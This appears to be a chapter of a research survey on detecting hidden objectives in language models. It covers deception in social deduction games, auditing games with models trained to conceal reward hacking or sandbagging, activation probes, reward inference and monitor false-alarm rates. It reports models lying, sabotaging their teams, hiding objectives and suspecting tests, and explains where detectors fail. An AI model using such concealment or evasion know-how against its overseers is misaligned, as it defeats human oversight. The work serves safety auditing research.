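The ideal player knows exactly what each move reveals, but language models have been much worse at judging this. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had them play The Chameleon. Three players know which of 16 words is the secret one, and a fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player says one word, then all four vote on who the chameleon is. If they identify the chameleon, it can still win by naming the secret word. The other three must therefore reveal enough to recognise one another without giving the word away.

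When GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, played all four seats, the group identified the chameleon in 64 of 100 games. The chameleon then named the secret word every time, so the other three players never won. They could have won 23% of games by ignoring the secret word, saying nothing informative and always voting for the first speaker. As in Aumann and Maschler's example, the players did worse by using their information than they would have by ignoring it.

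Telling two open models to be cryptic barely improved their results. Karabag and colleagues protected the secret better by altering the models' internal activations directly. With Llama 3.1, this cut the share of identified chameleons that guessed the word from 86% to 48%, so the model could apparently conceal more than it did in ordinary play. The secret in these games was a word, not an objective, so the results are only indirect evidence about hidden objectives. Later experiments with Werewolf test those more directly.

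The ideal player also updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always acts on them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that three open models with up to 70 billion parameters did neither. Over long interactions, the beliefs decoded from the models' activations drifted away from Bayesian updating. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. An agent with these weaknesses would probably leak its objective, as the people in Jacquemet and Koessler's experiment did. But it would also make ordinary mistakes, so a single suspicious move could be a blunder.

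Specialised programs can come much closer to the ideal. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) explains that an informed player never needs to randomise among more moves than there are possible types, which makes good policies computable even for games as large as football. An agent may also learn to hide its objective without calculating how to do so. Lewis and colleagues found that their negotiating models feigned interest in worthless items because training rewarded it, although nobody had designed them to do this.

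The calculation of what an agent loses by imitation assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the test. A language model that keeps no memory between conversations can gain from imitation only if its objective extends beyond the current conversation. The auditor also has to guess the discount factor, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Even a large loss doesn't guarantee that the agent will give itself away. If training has made innocent-looking moves a habit, the agent may keep making them even when it loses more than it could ever gain.

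## Spotting language models with secret objectives in social games

In the hidden-role game Werewolf, most players belong to a village and a few are secretly Werewolves, who try to kill the rest. Everyone expects the Werewolves to lie. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that keeps its role but secretly has a different objective, which the other players have less reason to expect.

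Their version has eight players: two Werewolves, four ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. By day, the players talk for up to eight turns and then vote on whom to eliminate. The village wins when both Werewolves have been eliminated, and the Werewolves win when there are as many of them as surviving villagers. Votes stay secret, and nobody learns the role of a player who dies.

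In ordinary games, every player's goal was for its own team to win. In the other games, the instructions gave one player a different goal, either just to survive, whichever team won, or for the opposing team to win. Fauchard and colleagues tested four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini) in each of the four roles, with 30 games for every combination of model, role and objective.

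### Effects on who won

The village won about 71% of ordinary games. One self-interested player on its side lowered this rate by about 14 percentage points on average, and by 37 points in the worst case, which involved a Doctor. Sabotage lowered it more, by as much as 57 points when the saboteur was a Seer, whose reports the other players have good reason to believe.

Thirty games is a small sample. When Llama 3.3 played a self-interested Doctor, the village won 40% of games instead of 67%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Self-interest caused a statistically significant fall in the village's win rate in only one of the 12 combinations of model and village role, while sabotage did so in all 12. The researchers would have needed nearly 200 games under each objective to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point fall in a single combination. The average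 fall across all 12 is stronger evidence because it is almost three times its standard error, even if the same 30 ordinary games per model served as the comparison for every role.

By the odds calculation used earlier for the raising program, an observer who saw only the results would need about 108 games on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a player was self-interested rather than ordinary. If a sabotaging Seer cut the win rate from 71% to 14%, about seven games would be enough. But the observer couldn't tell from the results whether a player wanted to lose or played badly. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* that a good decision in Werewolf may lose, or a poor one win, because of other players' mistakes.

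Self-interest is hard to detect in a Werewolf for a different reason. A Werewolf can survive to the end only if its team wins, so selfish and loyal Werewolves have reason to make many of the same moves. They differ mainly in how much they will risk for their partner. When one Werewolf cared only about surviving, the village won just 40% of games with Gemma and 33% with Qwen, so the selfish Werewolf's team did better than usual. An observer who looked for disloyalty in a team's poor results would probably miss it.

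### Private reasoning and public speech

The models wrote out private reasoning before they spoke. Fauchard and colleagues converted each passage of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and had a program sort the passages into three groups without seeing the objectives. For every model and role, the groups largely matched the three objectives. The main exception was the Werewolf, whose reasoning was often similar under the normal and self-interested objectives. When the researchers applied the same procedure to what the players said aloud, statements made under different objectives overlapped heavily.

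The first result is less impressive than it sounds because the reasoning often restates the assigned goal. One self-interested Villager's reasoning begins, "My sole objective is survival." The program may have grouped passages partly by phrases from the instructions. Anyone with access to such a passage could identify the objective without a program, but identifying it would be much harder if the model didn't write it down.

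Speech can still contain evidence despite this overlap. A Seer's false report uses almost the same words as a true one, so a method that compares meanings will place them close together. In one game, a sabotaging Seer planned to say it had checked a dead Villager and found them innocent, then use the resulting trust to turn the village against the Doctor. An observer with a record of the Seer's actual checks could test that claim.

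Fauchard and colleagues also counted how often players disclosed useful information, by searching for phrases used only for this purpose. Seers disclosed their role or a check in 53% of their statements in ordinary games, 37% when self-interested and 45% when sabotaging. The counts are rough, but they suggest that self-interested Seers held back. The other players couldn't make much use of this reticence, since a Seer who doesn't disclose the role looks like an ordinary Villager.

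Even a statistically significant difference in speech can be nearly useless for judging one player. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied language models playing Among Us, where impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. Before players voted someone out, 98.8% of impostors' statements were directives, such as instructions to other players, compared with 99.3% for honest crew members. Most of the rest were claims of fact. From this difference alone, an observer would need roughly 3,000 statements to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a player is an impostor.

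### Votes and night actions

Game theorists call speech "cheap talk" when it binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. Votes and night actions change the game directly, so a saboteur that votes against a Werewolf to look innocent may help eliminate the player it wants to protect. Imitation therefore involves the kind of loss calculated earlier.

The Doctor's choices show how informative such actions can be. This table gives the share of the time the Doctor protected itself. The last column gives the average number of nights an observer would need to reach 100 to 1 odds in favour of self-interest over the normal objective, starting from even odds.

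| Model | Normal objective | Survival only | Sabotage | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.0% | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% | 49 |

A game usually lasts only a few nights, so even Gemma's Doctor would rarely give itself away in one. The observer also needs records of ordinary games played by the same model, because Gemma's loyal Doctors protected themselves about as often as GPT-5 mini's saboteurs did.

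Voting also changed markedly when a player was sabotaging its team, but the votes that others cast against that player hardly changed, which suggests that they didn't suspect it. Fauchard and colleagues then tried warning the other players. Twice a day, the researchers asked each of them whether anyone was a "Rogue", meaning a player whose true objective differed from the usual one for their role. For every model, role and objective, the players said more than 90% of the time that there was no Rogue.

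These players had little evidence because the most informative actions were hidden from them. The question also didn't include the probability of a Rogue, and its instructions were to answer "None" if everyone seemed to be playing their role. We can therefore infer little from their failure about how an auditor with a full record would do.

Such an auditor would want the votes, the night actions and the true roles, along with the conversation. With the conversation alone, the auditor would know less than the players, because each player knows its own role. Secret actions are especially good evidence if the agent expects them to stay secret, because it has no reason to disguise them.

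A vote that ignores the evidence is weak grounds for suspecting sabotage. Gao and colleagues kept a running estimate of each player's probable role in nine-player Werewolf, and the models' actions agreed with it only about 21% of the time, even though no model's objective had been changed. A disagreement could be a mistake, a justified response to something another player said, or a deliberate deception.

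### Detecting ordinary hidden roles

Many more studies have tested whether language models can recognise opponents whose hidden goals come from the game's rules. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games, including six with hidden roles. Nine of the models failed to reliably beat random choice at finding opponents in at least one of those six. He and colleagues point out that this doesn't show those models were guessing. GPT-5 mini failed this test in only one of the six games. When playing for the village in Werewolf, it cast 77% of its votes against a Werewolf, compared with 39% expected from random voting. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, cast 16%, compared with an expected 43%.

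He and colleagues also replayed the games without discussion. In Werewolf, the share of votes that villagers other than the Seer cast against a Werewolf fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give. Villages played by GPT-5 mini won 30% of games, down from 96%. Replacing discussion with a private turn for each player to reason didn't help, so the benefit of discussion came from hearing the other players. Removing discussion had a smaller effect in Resistance, a game related to Avalon in which players can still see team proposals, votes and mission results. The spies' win rate rose from 59% to 70%.

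This is compatible with the overlapping speech in the experiment with changed objectives, because players can share facts about others without revealing much about their own aims. Discussion in Werewolf is valuable largely because it lets the Seer share what it has learned from its night actions. When the Seer is the saboteur, it uses discussion to spread false information.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared how language models and people play Mafia, another name for the same type of game. They ran 35 games among copies of GPT-4o and took 28 games between people from an existing collection. A detector based on GPT-4 Turbo used the daytime record of each game, with the roles of voted-out players removed, to predict which two players were mafia.

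| | Language-model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafia player | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Detector named both | 8% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do, but the gap of six or seven points is too small to support that, because it is about what chance would produce with this many games. The models also produced around 30,000 words per game and the people about 430, so the detector may have struggled with the length or style of the models' transcripts.

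Accuracy improved as the games went on. In the language-model games, the detector named at least one mafia player 31% of the time after the first day and 69% after the third. Part of this improvement requires no insight into anyone's behaviour, because the mafia choose the night victims, so those victims must be innocent. After two such deaths, a random guess among the other players would succeed 46% of the time.

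Models are also poor at the related task of spotting individual lies. In *WOLF* (2025), when other players flagged a Werewolf's statement as deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only 52%. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, so even a perfect lie detector would have nothing to flag in the other 69%.

### Sacrifices in Blood on the Clocktower

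A sacrifice can itself be part of a deception. In Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf, a good team tries to execute a Demon who kills a player each night. The Demon's evil teammates, called minions, know who it is. Many players have special powers, and some of the information they receive may be false. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team.

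In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who receives information about who might be evil. One minion had a power that didn't depend on staying alive, so the minion privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, writing "I'm expendable." The good team executed the minion, and a player whose power reveals executed players' roles confirmed that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

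The good players reasoned that an evil player wouldn't normally betray a teammate. That reasoning is sound if losing the teammate hurts the evil team, but this minion was of little use to its team alive, and the trust gained by betraying it was very valuable. An observer therefore has to estimate how much an action hurt that particular team, rather than how much such an action usually hurts.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against the older Opus 4.6. A minion who would become the new Demon if the old one died joined the calls for the Demon's execution. She also proposed that if the game continued afterwards, the village should execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. He accepted the deal, although he really was the Saint and his execution would make the evil team win. Her votes and speeches against the Demon were exactly what a loyal villager's would have been, but her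 private reasoning revealed the plan.

Patel reports that models on the good team also work together to expose such conspiracies. The models improved quickly during 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which means it should win about 92% of their games. Each model has a single rating for both sides of the game, so the ratings don't show whether models improved more at hiding or at detecting.

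### Prompted objectives and weak detectors

All the changed objectives in the Werewolf experiment came from instructions. A model that acquired an objective in training might pursue it without stating it, which would make its reasoning less revealing. It might also pursue the objective more or less consistently than a model following a prompt. The evidence from actions is more likely to apply to objectives acquired in training, since a Doctor that values its own survival has the same reason to protect itself wherever that value came from. But no one has shown that the rates in the table would be similar for these objectives.

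*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith and Chughtai, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Secretly changing the instructions solves part of this problem, because the researchers know which objective they assigned, but they must still assume that the model adopted it. The shifts in votes and night actions support the assumption that the model adopted the sabotage objective. However, a model might adopt an objective only partly, or pursue it only as part of playing a character.

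The detectors might also have failed because the models were weak, rather than because evidence was lacking. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to infer hidden roles from public records of play. Training raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf, so the records contained evidence that the untrained model had missed. The gains in Werewolf were largest on later days, when there was more evidence to combine.

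Sometimes a player's behavior gives no evidence of its secret objective. In Insider, one of the games that He and colleagues used, a group tries to guess a word by asking yes-or-no questions. One member secretly knows the word and must help the group find it without attracting attention, and the group then votes on who that member was. In games where someone found the word, GPT-5 mini's groups caught the insider only 26% of the time, about as often as random voting would. They asked good questions and found the word together, so a correct guess didn't help identify the insider. Qwen3-1.7B's groups caught the insider in 76% of such games, because they asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to name the word itself. The weaker model's poor questions worked much like a good probe, since they forced the insider to act differently from everyone else.

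An observer could train a detector for secret objectives the same way as Zhang and colleagues, given games in which the true objectives are known. Fauchard and colleagues have released all their games, which could provide examples, but only of self-interest and sabotage in Werewolf.

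## Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

In the Werewolf games with secretly changed objectives, an observer could use only what the players wrote and did. Developers auditing their own language model usually have more evidence. They can test it on any prompt as often as they like, search its training data, and record its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If two objectives lead to the same answers on every prompt tried so far, the training data may still show which one the developers rewarded.

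### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

To apply IRL to a language model, researchers treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the agent's move. They usually compare versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to write responses that a separate reward model scores highly. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the researchers look for a reward that is higher for the later version's answers. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are typically the numbers a network uses to represent a piece of text.

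Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to avoid toxic language. Their maximum-margin method looks for weights that widely separate the scores of non-toxic and toxic text, much as Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separated the observed policy from worse ones. On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the rewards recovered from the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and those from the larger model 89%. But the sentences used for fitting came from a public collection with toxicity labels and stood in for perfect demonstrations, and a real model's answers would differ less clearly in toxicity.

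The method also found many rewards that worked about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight good ones from the 60 it produced for the smaller model. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others mainly gave bonuses to harmless text. They see this variety as useful because a developer can pick whichever reward suits the task. But an auditor who wants to know the model's objective has recovered only part of the feasible set.

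Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep the whole spread of possible rewards instead of choosing one. If $\phi(o)$ lists the features of a response and θ the unknown weights, the probability that the trained model's response $o^+$ is better than the earlier model's response $o^-$ is

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}$$

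This is the logit response with two moves and α in place of η. The method starts from a broad prior over θ and updates it by approximate Bayes' rule, using five batches of paired responses.

When the aim was to avoid toxicity, the inferred reward scored the trained model's response higher in 75% of pairs for the model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for the one with 8 billion, where guessing would give 50%. When the aim was to be helpful, it did so in 73% of pairs for both models.

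The spread of possible rewards narrowed greatly over the five batches, but this doesn't show that it narrowed around the right one. The observer of the raising program became confident even when the true objective was missing from the list. On the smaller model, the five-round version ended up far more certain than a one-round version but was no better at choosing between responses (75.2% against 76.0%).

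Bou and colleagues got better evidence by training the original model on the inferred reward to see whether it would behave like the audited model. With the reward from the first round, the original model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward.

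The method also flags prompts on which the auditor shouldn't trust the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant marker words to some prompts and tested whether uncertainty about the reward could identify the responses to them. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen response to a marked prompt scores higher than one to an unmarked prompt, was between 0.86 and 0.88 for uncertainty and at most 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity score. Uncertainty also rose almost perfectly in step with how unusual the text was. Much of this follows from treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, because uncertainty about such a sum grows as the features take more extreme values. A flag therefore indicates that the text is unfamiliar, but doesn't show whether the language model is pursuing a different objective there.

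### Looking for reward hacking

Reward hacking is the kind of specification gaming in which a model earns a high training reward by a shortcut, such as padding its answers because the reward model favours long ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to find such shortcuts in a recovered reward. They assume that the trained model $\pi_E$ relates to the earlier model $\pi_0$ by

$$\pi_E(o \mid x) \propto \pi_0(o \mid x)\, e^{R(x,o)/\beta}$$

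where $x$ is the prompt. The rule has the same form as the one Cicero used, with the earlier model's habits in place of human ones. Rearranging it gives

$$R(x,o) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_E(o \mid x)}{\pi_0(o \mid x)} + Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ can be any amount that depends only on the prompt. Like the amounts that depend only on other players' moves in a game, it doesn't affect which response the model prefers. To avoid calculating these probabilities, Beigi and colleagues teach a neural network to score one response from the trained model above four from the earlier one, and they use its score as the reward.

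In tests on models trained with five known reward models, the recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. The two ordered 84% to 88% of response pairs the same way.

The next step is to break the recovered reward into parts a person can inspect. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, splits each score into contributions from those features. Beigi and colleagues then looked for suspicious features, meaning those that contributed unusually strongly to known examples of hacking. For padded answers they found 22, including features for restating a point and for adding needless caveats. The combined contribution of the suspicious features identified hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the kind of hacking. For padding the AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule for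 spotting padding.

The search needs about 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding a shortcut nobody has thought of. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same change in behaviour.

It follows from the formula that all of these comparisons can reveal only what changed between the two versions of the model. Suppose the earlier version already favoured one company's products, and RLHF did not change that preference. Both versions would favour those products equally, so the preference would not affect the ratio or appear in the recovered reward.

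These were also text tasks, not games. Each response was a single decision that nobody replied to, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on a record of bargaining or Diplomacy. The researchers had chosen the rewards themselves, and the models weren't trained to hide them.

### Searching for an aim that the model conceals

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. They then had four teams investigate the model in a blind auditing game, without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

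One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters, because teams also differ in skill and luck. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar result from a second exercise. Investigators had to identify models that underperformed on purpose, and access to the models' answers alone wasn't enough.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which a language model is the investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others. The 14 behaviours and four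 combinations of training produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
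|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the investigator chose, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than plain chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The investigator never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

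Some audits succeeded because the investigator found the right probe. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. In plain chat, the investigator rarely claimed to work there. When the tool made the target write messages as a user, the target wrote as users who said they were from Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different laboratories, and it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

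Access to activations helped less than the human exercises might suggest. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Often the investigator didn't use the evidence well. For example, one target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might partly fix this problem.

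How the target learned its behaviour affected the investigator's success more than most tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On that hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor of a real model won't know which group the model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues add that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

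Many of the planted behaviours are habits rather than objectives. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters people still has to ask whether the flattery serves a goal. One of the 14 behaviours comes closer to an objective in the sense used here, because the model steers conversations towards making users emotionally attached to it.

### Reading activations

In research on activations, a probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the text or the model. (It is unrelated to the probes that separate rival objectives by changing the opponent.) To detect deception, researchers train a probe on activations from honest and deceptive examples, then apply it to new cases.

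Games are a convenient source of examples. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a version of Among Us for language models in 2025 and used it to test whether such probes could detect deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also draws on games played in their software, and concludes that probes can catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. It labels each statement by whether the speaker is an impostor and, separately, by whether the statement is false. Crew members rarely lie, so the researchers got false statements from them by replaying the same moments with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood.

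The difference between these two labels matters to someone looking for an objective. In ordinary games nearly all the lies come from impostors, so a probe could score well by recognising either the role or the lie. A probe that recognised only lies would miss an impostor who was telling the truth, as a lie detector would in Werewolf.

Probes can also react to the wrong thing. In the sandbagging exercise, they were arguably the investigators' best method in the first phase, and they gave clearly higher scores to one of the models that was deliberately underperforming. But the opposing team had trained models to have harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, and these caused many false positives, so the investigators couldn't be sure what their probes were detecting. A later analysis found that comparing the scores with those from a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations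 would have avoided the problem.

Activations may be more useful for working out what an agent believes, and so for telling a mistake from an unusual goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square on grids with walls. They trained a probe to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the grid, and it labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one.

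This suggests that many of the errors came from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. The figure should be treated with caution because there are only four possible moves and sometimes more than one is best, so some mistakes would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced an imprecise map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they altered the activations directly, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they haven't established that the agent uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

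The agent's behaviour revealed an attraction to keys that its stated goal didn't explain. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model has learned from other text that keys are worth having in games. An auditor could find this kind of attraction without access to the model's internals, but only if they thought to put a key on the grid.

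Activations can also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carry a coding model's next step. They fed the heads' output into a second run of the same model and got it to describe that step in words. The description was correct about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and at least 90% of the time once the new line had begun, before the model had written any of the step.

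The prompt had listed those steps, so they weren't hidden. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on a model that had learned to give harmful advice. When a user complained about her husband, the description mentioned drastic action before the model had written a word, while the description for an ordinary model was more benign. They present this only as an example and note that the descriptions don't always match the answer. Even an accurate description gives only the next step, and the same step can serve many objectives, as the attack on an enemy's workers in StarCraft can.

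### Suspicion and false alarms

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A model's suspicion undermines tests in which it would have to sacrifice some of its hidden objective to imitate an innocent model. If it thinks a negotiation is a test, it may also conclude that the money isn't real, and then it gives up nothing by bargaining as an innocent model would.

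Rarity causes trouble even when a test works well. Suppose 1 agent in 100 has a hidden objective, and a test catches 90% of those agents while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Among 10,000 agents, 100 have a hidden objective and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The chance that a flagged agent really has a hidden objective is then

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

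For at least half of its flags to be correct, the test would have to flag fewer than 1% of agents without a hidden objective. A clean result is more informative, since only about 1 in 1,000 of the agents that pass has a hidden objective. This figure assumes that agents with hidden objectives haven't learned to pass the test.

High published scores can hide this problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified results. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 19%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and an agent's record may contain many turns. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest agent with 20 turns would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting.

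A second test can help a good deal if it fails for different reasons. In the example with 10,000 agents, a flag multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 18. A second flag from an equally good, independent test would multiply them by 18 again, raising the probability from 15% to about 77%. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes. It is better to pair a probe on activations with a record of game choices in which the agent gave something up, because there is no obvious reason that a quirk of wording that triggers the probe would also change those choices.
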